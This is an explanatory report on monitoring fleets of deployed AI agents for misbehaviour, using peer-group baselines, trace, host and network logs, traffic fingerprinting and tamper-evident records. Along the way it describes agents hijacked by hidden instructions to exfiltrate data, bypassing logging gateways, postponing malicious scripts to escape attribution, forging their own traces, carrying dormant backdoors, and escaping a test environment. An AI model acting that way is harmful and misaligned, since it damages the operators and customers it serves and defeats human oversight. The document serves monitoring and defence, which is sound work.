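# Detecting misbehaving deployed AI agents from partially observed traffic and behaviour

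## What is being detected and how comparison with similar agents helps

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from an expected pattern. Banks use it to check card payments, factories to check machinery, and security teams to check logins. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. To detect anomalies among them, a monitor learns how similar agents normally behave, measures how far each agent's activity departs from that norm, and refers the largest deviations to someone who can investigate.

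The reason to work this way is that nobody can read everything that thousands of agents do, and the arrangements for supervising them are still new. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature model for governing them.

The comparison is hard because agents change for legitimate reasons, so a norm from last month can already be wrong. Monitors also rarely see everything that agents do or tell one another.

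### The terms, applied to an invented fleet

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 customer-service agents, in five roles of 200: refunds, deliveries, account changes, technical support and complaints. Each agent does 50 runs a day, so each role does 10,000 and the whole fleet does 50,000. Every figure about this company is made up.

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with its instructions, memory and permissions, so two refund agents that share a model but have different spending limits are different agents. A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task. For example, a customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle, and the agent investigates, issues the refund and closes the case. During a run, the agent makes *tool calls*, which are requests to programs outside the model, such as a query to the order database.

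The *trace* is the ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls and results, each with a time stamp. For the kettle, it might hold the customer's message, two database queries and their answers, a payment of £30 and a reply. Logging systems differ in how much of this they keep. Wang and colleagues sort them by whether they capture the whole run, individual calls to models and tools, or messages between agents.

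The obvious *comparison group* for any one refund agent is the other 199 refund agents (security vendors write "peer group"). The monitor uses their activity to compute a *baseline*, a statistical description of normal behaviour. For example, the baseline might be that a refund run takes three to nine tool calls and ends in a payment 60% of the time. An *anomaly* is activity far from the baseline, such as a refund run with 70 tool calls, and the *anomaly score* measures how far it is.

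*Misbehaviour* is action outside what the operator authorised or the task called for, whatever the cause. A refund agent that pays £400 into a stranger's account misbehaves, whether the model made a mistake or followed instructions hidden in a customer's email. The definition also covers the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised the servers of Hugging Face, a host for AI models. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) gives this incident as a reason for continuous monitoring.

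*Drift* is gradual change in an agent's behaviour caused by memory, new tasks, model updates or contact with other agents. Suppose a refund agent keeps notes on past cases and infers from them that a photograph of the damage settles most disputes. By March it asks for a photograph every time. The agent is not misbehaving, but its behaviour no longer matches a baseline recorded in January.

*Partial observability* means that the monitor sees only some agents, some channels or some features of the activity. If the company logs every query to its order database but not the notes that agents leave for one another in a shared file, two agents could collude through the file and the log would show only two agents processing refunds.

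### An anomaly need not be misbehaviour

Whether activity is unusual and whether it is permitted are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes. In the invented fleet they might look like this:

| | Permitted | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Anomalous** | A refund run takes 70 tool calls because the customer is returning 60 items | A deliveries agent exports 4,000 customer records in one night |
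| **Not anomalous** | The kettle refund | A refund agent approves payments of ordinary size, at the ordinary rate, to an accomplice who bought nothing |

The 60-item return takes an investigator ten minutes to check. The accomplice is the more serious problem, because no threshold on payment size or rate will detect him. The monitor would have to record something else, such as whether each payment matches an order.

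*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers finding unsanctioned agents on company computers, describes an experiment in which an AI agent and an ordinary program ran the same script through the same shell with the same pattern of connections. They differed only in the remote service they contacted, so a detector that ignores the identity of that service has to flag both or neither. Whether a tool is authorised depends on identity and policy, and behavioural data does not include the policy.

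An anomaly score therefore cannot prove misbehaviour on its own. Bolton and Hand (2002) write in *Statistical Fraud Detection* that statistics alone can seldom establish that a fraud took place, but can rank cases so that investigators start with the most suspicious.

Some of the literature on agents uses "anomaly" differently. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) defines an anomaly as any event before, during or after execution that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion, including invented facts, malformed tool calls and agents that never stop. Under this definition, a failure that every agent in the fleet commits daily is still an anomaly, although it is normal in the statistical sense. The two senses overlap often enough to cause confusion when results from one body of work are cited in the other.

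### Counting right and wrong alarms

The detector flags a case when its score is far enough from the baseline to cross a threshold. Three standard measures are then ratios of the counts in the four cells. The *false-positive rate* is the share of normal cases that the detector flags. *Recall* is the share of bad cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are bad.

Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of simulated office tasks, and had a language model check every action. Of the 149 runs, 81 were unsafe and 68 safe. The checker flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs (its recall) and 11.8% of the safe ones (its false-positive rate), which works out to 66 and 8 runs. Its precision is therefore 66 out of 74, or 89%.

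That precision would be lower in deployment, because more than half the test runs were unsafe and precision falls as misbehaviour becomes rarer, even if the other two figures hold. Test sets in this literature often contain a large share of misbehaviour. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers eleven detectors of compromised or anomalous agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the test sets that also contained normal examples.

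Recall also depends on whether a "case" is a run or an agent. Suppose one refund agent misbehaves in all 50 of its runs in a day and the detector flags one run. Recall is then 2% by run and 100% by agent. Both figures are correct, but a company that only needs to find the agent will care about the second.

*Detection delay* is the time between the start of misbehaviour and the alarm. If an agent starts misbehaving at 9 a.m. and sets off an alarm at 3 p.m., the delay is six hours, during which the agent will have done about a dozen runs.

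### Rules, baselines and models that read traces

Anomaly detection is one of three ways to find misbehaviour automatically. The oldest alternative is a *rule* or *signature*, a pattern that matches a known bad action, such as any payment above £500 with no order number. The newest is a language model that checks the trace for misbehaviour.

Rules use little compute, run fast and are easy to explain. They can also catch forbidden actions that have become common. If half the refund agents skip the identity check, the baseline will treat skipping it as normal, but a rule that requires the check will flag every case. However, a rule covers only what its author thought of. To reduce compute, Zhang and colleagues tried a version of their system that used rules to select which actions the language model would examine. The rules missed a software upgrade and a call from Python code that was not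 on their keyword list. They also missed two browser clicks because the log had recorded the button's number and not its label.

A baseline built from similar agents does not require a list of bad actions, so it can detect misbehaviour that nobody foresaw. It is also well suited to detecting harm that comes from how often an agent does something. For example, looking up a customer's record is a permitted part of the job, but forty lookups in one run are worth investigating if similar agents make five.

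A model that reads the trace can use its meaning. For example, it can notice that the agent gave "item arrived broken" as the reason for a refund when the customer had written that the item was fine, which the counts would not reveal. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) says that telling malicious activity from merely unusual activity takes knowledge of the person's role, the current task and the data involved. It blames the lack of this knowledge for the many false alarms that both rules and learned models produce when used to detect dishonest employees. But reading traces uses many tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The full check in Zhang and colleagues' test used 47,800 per run, and at that rate the invented fleet would need about 2.4 billion a day. A model that reads one trace at a time also cannot recognise that forty look-ups are a lot unless someone supplies the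 figures for the rest of the group.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares all three on the same events in a simulated company with 200 staff, 23 software services and 26 types of attack. The systems monitored people, devices and services, not AI agents, so the figures apply only loosely to AI agents. "Fusion" in the table means the system pooled weak signals about the same person, device or service and gave more weight to the rare ones.

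| Detector | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Fusion, with tuned rules | 63% | 11 | 63% |

On these numbers, a behaviour baseline is a poor alarm by itself but useful alongside other detection methods. The test was somewhat hard on baselines because they had only twelve hours to learn what was normal, but it was easier than real use in that the simulated staff were more alike than real people and every system kept complete logs. Canale also found that only a baseline caught bulk data theft that showed up in a single log. The pipelines missed it until the system had a separate norm for each account, database table and hour of the day, which then caught 29 of 39 cases.

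The language model reviewed the alerts as the final step and removed 90% of the false alarms it saw. It also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks, and more when the attacker had planted a cover story in a field the model would read. Such a story does not change a count of database queries, which is a reason to keep counting them even when a capable reviewer is available.

### From audit logs to peer groups

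Until the 1980s, administrators mostly read system logs after an incident to find out what had happened. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* proposed in 1986 that a computer could watch for intrusions as they occurred, on the hypothesis that abnormal patterns in a system's audit records would reveal security violations. Her design uses metrics and statistical models to profile how each subject (such as a user) normally treats each object (such as a file), and applies rules to detect departures from that profile. She meant the model to be independent of any particular system, weakness or type of intrusion, which is why it is still recognisable in products today.

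Banks faced a similar task with far more accounts. Bolton and Hand noted that the norm for an account can come from its own past or from similar accounts. Some customers keep one card for petrol and another for groceries, so an odd purchase on either card stands out against their own history. A new customer has no history, so the bank has to rely on how new customers usually behave.

*Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, by Weston, Hand and colleagues, describes a method that finds, for each credit card account, a group of accounts that have behaved similarly. It assumes that they will continue to behave alike and flags an account that diverges from its group. This avoids most of the false alarms that comparing each account with its own past would raise in December, when almost everyone spends more than in autumn. The paper also deals with groups that themselves contain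 fraud, and warns that some accounts have no group good enough for the method to work.

Companies began applying the approach to their own staff in the early 2010s. IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics* attributes the change to attackers who used legitimate accounts, whom defences at the edge of the network could not stop and signature-based detection missed. In 2015 the analyst firm Gartner named the wider category "user and entity behavior analytics", to include devices and applications as well as people. In its first guide to the market, as quoted by the vendor Varonis (2015), Gartner advised buyers to favour products that profile users together with their peer groups and devices.

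Gartner's *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018) lists cautions that apply to AI agents almost word for word. It warns that a system which learns only from unlabelled activity can detect that behaviour is abnormal but not that it is bad. It also warns that the work of developers and administrators is often too irregular to yield a usable baseline, and that if a peer group is already behaving badly when profiling begins, its bad behaviour becomes the norm.

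### What is different about AI agents

Several cues that help detect misbehaving employees don't work for agents. A login at three in the morning may be suspicious for an employee but is normal for an agent. Agents also normally work at high volume and can call dozens of services within seconds. These points come from *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security executive at Exabeam. Exabeam sells behaviour analytics, so it has an interest in the piece's conclusion that agents need their own baselines, but the observations are sound.

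Agents, however, come in copies. The invented company's 200 refund agents share the same model, instructions and permissions, while no bank has 200 customers with the same income, habits and shopping list. Differences among the agents come from their tasks, their memories and chance, so they should form a tighter comparison group than any set of people. But their tasks vary a great deal. Wang, Pei and colleagues point out that ordinary software largely does what its program logic specifies, while an agent chooses its tools as it goes along. Two refund runs can therefore have little in common and both be fine.

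Copies of an agent also share its faults. A hidden instruction that fools one refund agent will probably fool the rest, and if all 200 encounter it in the same week, none will stand out from the others.

People change jobs one at a time, but replacing a model can change the behaviour of every refund agent overnight. Suppose a company has 200 of these agents, and a new model raises the average run from six tool calls to nine. A detector that compares each agent with its own past flags all 200, which is useless. A detector that compares the agents with each other flags only the one that went from six calls to 25. But if the new model has a defect that makes all 200 agents overpay, comparing them with each other finds nothing, while comparing them with their own past finds the problem at once. Peer comparison hides any change that all the agents share, so a company that relies on it also needs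 a record of how the group used to behave.

According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), detecting slow change requires baselines that persist from one session to the next, which current frameworks for deploying agents do not provide. The survey also describes a threat that such baselines would miss, a backdoor in the model's weights that lies dormant until a particular input triggers it. There is no anomaly to find before the trigger, but the survey also claims that even the triggered behaviour is indistinguishable from intended behaviour to anyone who does not know the trigger. That seems too strong. If a backdoor makes one of 200 refund agents send the customer list to an unfamiliar address, something the other 199 have never done, a monitor that can see outgoing connections can flag it without knowing the trigger.

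## Choosing what to record when only part of the activity is visible

A detector can only compare activity that somebody recorded, so the first decision is where to put the recorder. Suppose one of the invented company's refund agents has permission to run small scripts. It reads an email that contains hidden instructions, and it runs a script that sends 4,000 customer records to an outside server. Five places could hold a record of the theft:

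| Place | What it shows | What it misses | Who has access | Could the agent alter the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own trace | The email, the model's replies and a tool call to run a script | What the script did | The team that runs the agent | Yes, if it can write to the log or to the program that keeps it |
| Gateway to models and tools | Every request that passes through, with its parameters | Requests that take another route, including the script's upload | The company's platform team | Not directly, but it may be able to go round the gateway |
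| Host computer | The files the script read and the connection it opened | Activity on other machines | The computer's administrators | Only with administrator rights |
| Network | The time, size and direction of the upload, and usually its destination | The content, and which program sent it | The network team, and any outsider on the path | No, but it can disguise its traffic |
| Service acted on | A query for 4,000 records, and the account that made it | Everything the agent did elsewhere | The owner of the service, often another company | Only by breaking into the service |

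### From the agent's log to the service it acts on

The trace is the easiest record to get, because most software for building agents can write one, and it holds the agent's instructions and stated reasons in order. However, it doesn't show what a script does once the agent runs it. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command takes an agent out of view of this kind of logging. The trace would show only that the script ran successfully. The process that runs the agent also tends to write the trace. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), checks inside that process are the most common kind in practice and the weakest, because one fault can disable both the agent's restraint and the check on it.

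A gateway is a program that stands between agents and the models or tools they call. Its log is useful only if it includes the parameters of each call. The entry "Refund agent 17 called the payments service" would be the same whether the agent refunded a customer for a kettle or paid £400 to a stranger. The log is complete only if agents have no other route to the models and tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that, for most agents, a single setting determines where they send their model requests. An agent that can edit its own settings could therefore bypass the gateway unless a firewall blocks other routes.

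Recording on the host computer closes the gap that scripts leave. Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. It records the text that the agent exchanges with its model, copied before encryption or after decryption, along with the programs started, files opened and connections made. It then matches the actions to the text. AgentSight attributes an action to the agent if the agent's process, or a process descended from it, carried it out. An action within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model probably resulted from that reply, and a file name or address that appears in both strengthens the link.

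In one test of AgentSight, a coding agent followed a link in a project's documentation to a page with hidden instructions, then sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second language model concluded from those 37 that the agent's actions did not fit its task. Recording slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

This method loses track of work that the agent postpones. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler starts the script, so the new process does not descend from the agent. There is also no model reply recent enough to explain it.

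AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a label and attaches the label to any file the agent writes as a result. When the scheduler opens the file, the label passes to the new process and then to its network connection, so an investigator can trace the connection back to the original request. The same mechanism linked a session that left a malicious instruction in a file to a later session in which the agent followed it.

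AgentLoupe added up to 8% to running time. Its accuracy is less clear, because Bao and colleagues tested it on two cases and have not measured how often a label spreads to unrelated activity or fails to spread when it should. If a label spread to unrelated activity, a baseline of the agent's behaviour would include other programs' work.

The operator of a service that an agent acts on has good evidence of what happened to the service but may not know who was responsible. That is easy to fix when the company running the agent also owns the service, as the invented company owns its order database. When different companies are involved, each has only part of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) illustrates this with the intrusion into Hugging Face. The operator of a service under attack can see the harmful actions, the accounts and the traffic, but these do not identify the model's vendor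 or the session behind the agent. The vendor has detailed logs tied to accounts, but an outside complaint gives it no efficient way to find the responsible run among its many concurrent sessions. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately discovered anomalous activity in the evaluation that had caused it.

### How encrypted traffic reveals behaviour

The network is sometimes the only place from which a company can watch an agent, for example when a supplier runs it. Agents normally encrypt what they send. Encryption hides the content of a packet (the unit in which networks carry data) but not its size, its direction or the time at which it passes. An observer can turn these into evidence of behaviour as follows:

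1. Write down the time *t*, size *s* and direction *d* of every packet. A run becomes a list of triples (*t*, *s*, *d*).
2. Group consecutive packets that travel in the same direction into *bursts*. The kettle refund might begin with 12 kilobytes to the model, followed by a 2-kilobyte reply that trickles in over two seconds. After a half-second pause, while the agent queries the order database, comes a burst of 13 kilobytes that carries the conversation so far and the result of the query.
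3. Summarise the run in numbers, such as the bytes in a typical burst, the length of the pauses and the number of packets in each second.
4. Train a classifier on runs whose agent or task is already known, then have it find the known pattern that a new run most resembles.

The method works because many services send a model's reply piece by piece as the model generates it. Packet sizes therefore reflect the lengths of the pieces of text, and the gaps between packets reflect the model's speed. Tool use also changes the traffic pattern. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) show in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* that generating an image produces a short text description, a wait and then a large burst, while a plain conversation produces fairly even traffic.

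Their system, AgentPrint, counts packets and bytes in successive time intervals and passes the counts to a neural network. It identified which of 50 agents a user was talking to with an F1 score of 0.866 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). That score applies when the traffic always comes from one of the 50. When traffic could also come from agents outside the training set, the median score stayed above 0.80. The researchers wrote their prompts to make each agent use its speciality, which made the task easier, because an email-writing agent that answers a casual question about health leaves a much less distinctive trace.

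Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested the approach at larger scale in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded 60,000 exchanges between a user and one of ten models, and 2,838 runs by teams of agents. (Those are the abstract's counts. The body of the paper has 3,970 usable team runs, and its best accuracy on them is about 86%, where the abstract has 90.7%. The figures below come from the body.)

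The most useful result for choosing which traffic features to keep is that burst statistics alone were enough to identify the model 94.2% of the time, compared with 95.7% for all 168 features together. With total volume and direction, the figure was 30.2%.

The teams had two to five agents and worked on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs, analysing contracts and bargaining. The observer saw traffic between agents and their model but never the messages between agents. A monitor in that position would have to estimate those messages or do without them. In the "graph" arrangement every agent could talk to every other, and in the "star" a central planner coordinated them. The table gives the share of runs whose kind of task the classifier identified correctly, averaged over the ten kinds. Guessing would score 10%.

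| Traffic seen | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Whole team | 85.3% | 86.0% |

The classifier identified the team's task from one agent's traffic at least two-thirds of the time, which is encouraging for a company that can monitor only some of its agents. But the setting was artificial, because every team used the same small model on the researchers' own server and the classifier was given the start and end of each run.

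The patterns also shift when someone changes the system for legitimate reasons. A classifier trained on one team arrangement fell from 83% to 52% when tested on the other. Rewording the prompts cut accuracy at identifying models from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, cut it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. A company that learned a baseline from traffic would get an alarm for every such change it didn't know about.

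Both papers study eavesdropping, and the accuracy they report is for identifying an agent, model or task from a known list, not for detecting misbehaviour. A refund to an accomplice can produce the same traffic as a refund to a customer, and a classifier that labels both "refund" is right both times. Traffic could plausibly reveal a change of activity, such as a refund agent whose bursts start to look like a coding agent's, but neither paper measures how often that would work.

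### Finding agents that nobody registered

Employees also install or write their own agents, which belong to no comparison group. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a vendor's finding that its customers' security teams see roughly a third of the AI in use at their organisations. Network monitoring cannot distinguish an approved program from an unapproved one that calls the same provider, and it misses models that run on an employee's own laptop, because they produce no outside traffic.

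The paper sorts the agents found on company computers into nine classes:

- command-line coding agents
- desktop applications
- code editors built around AI
- AI add-ons for ordinary editors
- programs that run models locally
- browsers that act for the user
- frameworks for building agents
- home-made scripts
- supporting infrastructure, such as the servers that give agents their tools

It also distinguishes six layers of evidence: the software's identity, its running processes, its network connections, its installation records, its configuration and its history of use. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left evidence in all six layers on the test machine. A short home-made script left evidence in two layers, in the form of a connection to a model service and a command shell. Both disappear when the script stops.

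Once an hour, the paper's detector reads the lists of processes and connections that Windows keeps. It compares the remote addresses with a catalogue of 184 entries for model services and reports any program that connects to one of these services and has started a shell. It also searches for 39 known tools by traces such as their file names and settings. When it finds an unapproved agent, it notifies the user but does not block anything.

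In the test, the detector caught all 12 synthetic agents in at least three of five repetitions and flagged none of nine ordinary programs. Two rules based only on behaviour each flagged four of the nine. The test ran on one laptop, and the researchers had already used some of the same cases to correct the detector. Even without that reuse, 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true recall as low as 74%.

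The timing of the tests also made detection easier, because each scan ran soon after the agent had started. Many model services share network addresses with unrelated sites, so the detector often has to rely on Windows' temporary record of the names the computer recently looked up. Entries lasted one to five minutes for the services tested. When the researchers left agents connected for six minutes, the detector could no longer identify the service after 295 seconds, so an hourly scan would usually miss them. In a separate test, 15 of 40 scans detected an agent that connected intermittently.

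The detector found no trace of an agent running inside WSL 2, a Linux system within Windows, because Windows' own lists do not include activity there. According to the paper, the same should be true of other virtual machines and of containers, which are isolated environments for running software, but these were not tested. Agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud leave nothing on the laptop to find. To cover these cases, a company needs records from its virtualisation software, its network or its cloud accounts.

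The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds between scans and one that reached its model through an intermediary that was not in the catalogue. A user with administrator rights can switch the detector off, so the paper recommends an alert for any computer that sends no scan report for more than a day.

### Tying each event to one agent, version and role

Even when the company knows which agents it runs, its logs still need to identify the agent behind each event. Suppose each of the 200 refund agents makes 200 database queries a day, and one of them starts copying customer records and makes 2,000. If every agent has its own credentials, the database log shows one agent making ten times as many queries as its peers. If all 200 share one service account, the company can't compare them with each other, and the log shows only that total queries rose from 40,000 to 41,800, a 4.5%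 increase that could be due to a busy Monday.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* points out that when an agent uses a person's credentials, nobody can tell its actions from the person's in any later log, so any baseline for that account mixes the two. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that if an agent serves several people and nobody records which of them it served on each task, an investigator can find the agent at fault without learning who is accountable. The paper recommends a persistent identifier and a named owner for each agent, with no shared or borrowed credentials, and says that mature standards already provide the technology.

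A monitor might try to recognise agents by their behaviour instead of their credentials, as AgentPrint does. *AI Identity* (2026) rejects this because the same prompt can lead an agent to act differently each time. AgentPrint's results contradict that less than they seem to, because its agents had different specialities. Refund agents 17 and 18 are copies of each other, so there is little reason to expect their traffic to differ in any stable way.

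The record also needs the model version. Suppose half the refund agents have received a new model that raises the average run from six tool calls to nine. Without the version, the monitor groups all the agents together, with an average of 7.5 calls. An agent on the old model that now makes nine calls per run looks ordinary in that group, although it is 50% above the average for the old model.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every log entry include an identifier cryptographically linked to the agent's model version and configuration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks companies to verify credentials again when an agent or its model changes, and to issue credentials that expire and cannot be passed on by the agent.

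The agent's role also matters because it affects which behaviour is normal. Thirty refunds in a day is normal for a refund agent and strange for one that handles technical support. The role should come from the company's register, because an agent that reports its own role could claim whichever one makes its behaviour look normal.

A name is only reliable if the record containing it is reliable. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's proposal that is still work in progress, addresses missing and forged records. Every event would carry a signature, a sequence number and a hash of the previous event (a short code computed from that event's contents). If someone deletes event 512, the monitor receives 511 and then 513, and the hash in 513 does not match 511.

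The proposal lets either the agent or its host sign the trace. It is safer for the host to sign, because an agent that holds its own key can sign a false account of what it did. Neither arrangement reveals actions missing from the trace, so a company also needs a separate record from another source. If the payments service lists 51 payments by refund agent 17 and the agent's signed trace lists 50, someone should find out why.

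### What fuller recording costs in privacy

The most informative records are also the most intrusive. A full trace of the kettle refund could contain the customer's name, address and bank details. A host recorder that copies text before encryption may also collect passwords.

Sharif's proposal would require companies to keep personal data in events to a minimum, encrypt what they store, limit how long they keep it, and replace identifiers with hashes where the monitor only needs to match them. Hashes suit statistical detection because the monitor can detect that twelve refund agents paid the same account without identifying its owner. They are less useful to a reviewer who has to judge whether the customer's story justified the refund. Deleting data when a customer exercises a legal right to erasure can also break part of the chain that protects the log from tampering.

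Keeping only metadata reduces the intrusion on privacy but does not eliminate it. Zhang, Deng and colleagues inferred which of 12 occupational groups a person belongs to from the mix of agents they consult. For 49 real participants, the right group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a detector that stores tool names but no conversations, and warns that the detector's hourly findings still add up to a timeline of when each employee works with an agent.

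According to the paper's interpretation of European data-protection law, employers should assume that such a detector needs a formal impact assessment. They also cannot rely on consent as the legal basis for the monitoring, because employees are rarely free to refuse. In France, employers with at least fifty staff must consult the works council before introducing the detector.

A reasonable compromise for the invented company is to keep identifiers, counts and key parameters for every run, and to keep the full text for a few weeks in a store that investigators may open only after an alert or for a random audit. If misbehaviour goes unnoticed for longer than that, investigators will have the identifiers, counts and parameters but not the conversation that explains them. This is a stronger reason to keep the text longer when agents move money than when they answer questions about deliveries.

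### The minimum record

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging both agents' identities, the task, the permissions used, the time and the outcome whenever one agent calls another. These fields, together with Sharif's sequence numbers and the version and role discussed above, make a workable minimum, and none of them requires the text of a conversation.

| Field | Question it answers |
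|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which agent did this? |
| Owner, and the person served | Who is accountable, and for whom was the agent acting? |
| Model version and configuration | Did the behaviour change because someone changed the agent? |
| Role, from the company's register | Which agents should the monitor compare it with? |
| Run identifier, and that of any run that delegated the task | Which task was this part of, and who started it? |
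| Time | When did it happen, and how fast did events follow one another? |
| Sequence number and hash of the previous event | Is a record missing or altered? |
| Tool or service called, with key parameters such as amount, hashed recipient and number of records | What did the agent do, and how much of it? |
| Permissions used | Was the agent authorised to do it? |
| Outcome: completed, failed or rejected | Did the action take effect? |
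| Sender, recipient and size of each message between agents | Which agents are in contact? |
| Where the record came from, and who signed it | Could the agent have written or changed it? |

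## Choosing the comparison group and learning its baseline

Once a monitor can identify each agent in its records, it needs a norm to compare that agent with. The norm can come from the agent's own past, from other agents with the same role or build, or from whichever agents have behaved most like it so far. The choice matters because the same activity can look ordinary by one norm and extreme by another. A monitor can also combine norms. The book chapter *Descriptive Analytics for Fraud Detection* allows for a norm based on the average customer at one moment, on one customer over time, or on both.

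### What each comparison has to offer

An agent's own history reflects its peculiarities, such as an unusual mix of customers or a long memory. If the company uses that history as the baseline, it doesn't have to decide which agents are alike, and it can monitor even an agent with no counterpart. But a history takes time to collect. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends two to four weeks of data for each agent, which is 700 to 1,400 runs at the invented company's 50 runs a day. A legitimate action that occurs in only one run in 1,000 may well not appear in that period, in which case it will look unprecedented when it first occurs.

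Using an agent's own history as the baseline also makes its early behaviour the norm, good or bad. If an agent has leaked customer records since its first day, leaking is part of its baseline.

A group fixed by role or build provides data much faster. The 200 agents in one role together do 10,000 runs on the first day, which should include about ten examples of that one-in-1,000 action. Fixed groups suit cases where somebody already knows who is alike. Weston and colleagues cite employees with the same job description and an IBM system for detecting health-care fraud that forms groups by geography and speciality. The drawback is that two agents with the same role in the register may do rather different work.

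A new agent has no history of its own, so its comparison group is the only source of a norm. But newcomers don't always behave like established members, or like each other. Bolton and Hand note that among people with new credit card accounts, first-time users tend to be tentative, while those transferring a debt from another card are not. A new complaints agent with an empty memory might look up more records than one with months of notes on past cases, so it would be fairer to compare its first week with the first weeks of earlier complaints agents, provided they ran on the same model.

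Grouping agents by past similarity doesn't depend on the register. It can put together agents that do the same work under different job titles, and separate agents that have the same title but little else in common. But it needs a history for every agent, so it doesn't work for new ones, and it takes more work to set up.

### A score based on medians

Suppose the monitor records how many customer records each of the 200 complaints agents looks up per run, averaged over a day. Seven of the agents have these figures:

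7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 34

The median, or middle value, is 12. The distances from 12 are 5, 3, 1, 0, 2, 3 and 22, and the median of those distances is 3. This second number is the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), a measure of how much the agents usually differ. The *robust z-score* of an agent with figure *x* is then:

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score, which divides the distance from the mean by the standard deviation. In a bell-shaped distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by 1 / 0.6745, or 1.4826, converts it to one standard deviation. The agent with 34 lookups has a robust z-score of 22 / 4.45, or about 4.9.

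The outlying agent's ordinary z-score is only 2.2, because its own figure raises the mean to 14.6 and the standard deviation to 9.0. The maximum ordinary z-score in a group of *n* is (*n* − 1)/√*n*, so no member of a group of seven can score above 2.27, however extreme its behaviour. A detector with a threshold of 3 cannot flag any agent in a group of ten or fewer. Leaving each agent out of its own group's baseline solves this if only one agent is extreme. Medians also help if several are.

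### When the two comparisons disagree

Suppose that all 200 complaints agents also have a median of 12 and a MAD of 3. Over its own past runs, Agent 61, the one that makes 34 lookups, has a median of 30 and a MAD of 4. Agent 140 has a median of 12 and a MAD of 3 over its past runs. One night the company installs a software update. Afterwards, Agent 140 makes 24 lookups per run, and the group's median is also 24.

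| Agent | Lookups per run | z against its own history | z against the group on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61, before the update | 34 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 140, after the update | 24 | 2.7 | 0 |

Agent 61 has differed from its group for as long as records have been kept. It may do different work, such as handling complaints from business customers with hundreds of orders, or the register may list the wrong role for it. It may also have been copying customer records since it went into service. An investigator can start by checking which cases it receives. If its work is different, the company should find it a better comparison group. Judging it only by its own history would stop the alerts even if it had been copying records all along.

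Agent 140 and the other agents all changed. The update is the obvious explanation, and the company can check it by seeing whether the change began when the update was deployed and affected only the agents that received it. Sharif's proposal for monitoring agents requires a signed record of every deployment so that an abrupt shift with no deployment before it can be treated as a warning sign.

However, the group score would not reveal a defect that the update gave to all 200 agents, so the company should also compare the group's median with its own past. Suppose this median had stayed close to 12 for months, with a day-to-day MAD of 0.5. A jump to 24 would then have a z-score of 16, compared with 2.7 for Agent 140 alone, because individual agents' daily variation largely cancels out in the median.

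If an agent scores high on both comparisons, it has changed and the others have not. This is usually the best reason to investigate, because neither a long-standing difference in its work nor a change to the whole group explains both scores.

### How peer group analysis finds similar accounts

Bolton and Hand described peer group analysis in 2001, and Weston and colleagues developed it for credit card accounts, where no register lists which customers are alike. Their version works as follows:

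1. Align the accounts in time. Card transactions happen at irregular moments, so the method summarises each account over fixed periods using three numbers: the mean amount spent, the number of transactions, and how evenly the transactions spread over 17 categories (16 kinds of merchant, plus cash machines).
2. Pick the most similar accounts. The researchers divided each account's history into eight periods, which gives 24 numbers per account. They rescaled every period so that the population had the same spread in each, since otherwise a period with unusually varied spending could dominate the comparison. An account's peers are the accounts whose 24 numbers lie closest to its own.
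3. Track them forward. Every midnight, the method computes the same three numbers over the past seven days for the target account and its 100 closest peers. It skips any peer that made no transactions in that period and takes the next closest.
4. Measure how far the target lies from the mean of its peers, and flag it if the distance exceeds a threshold.

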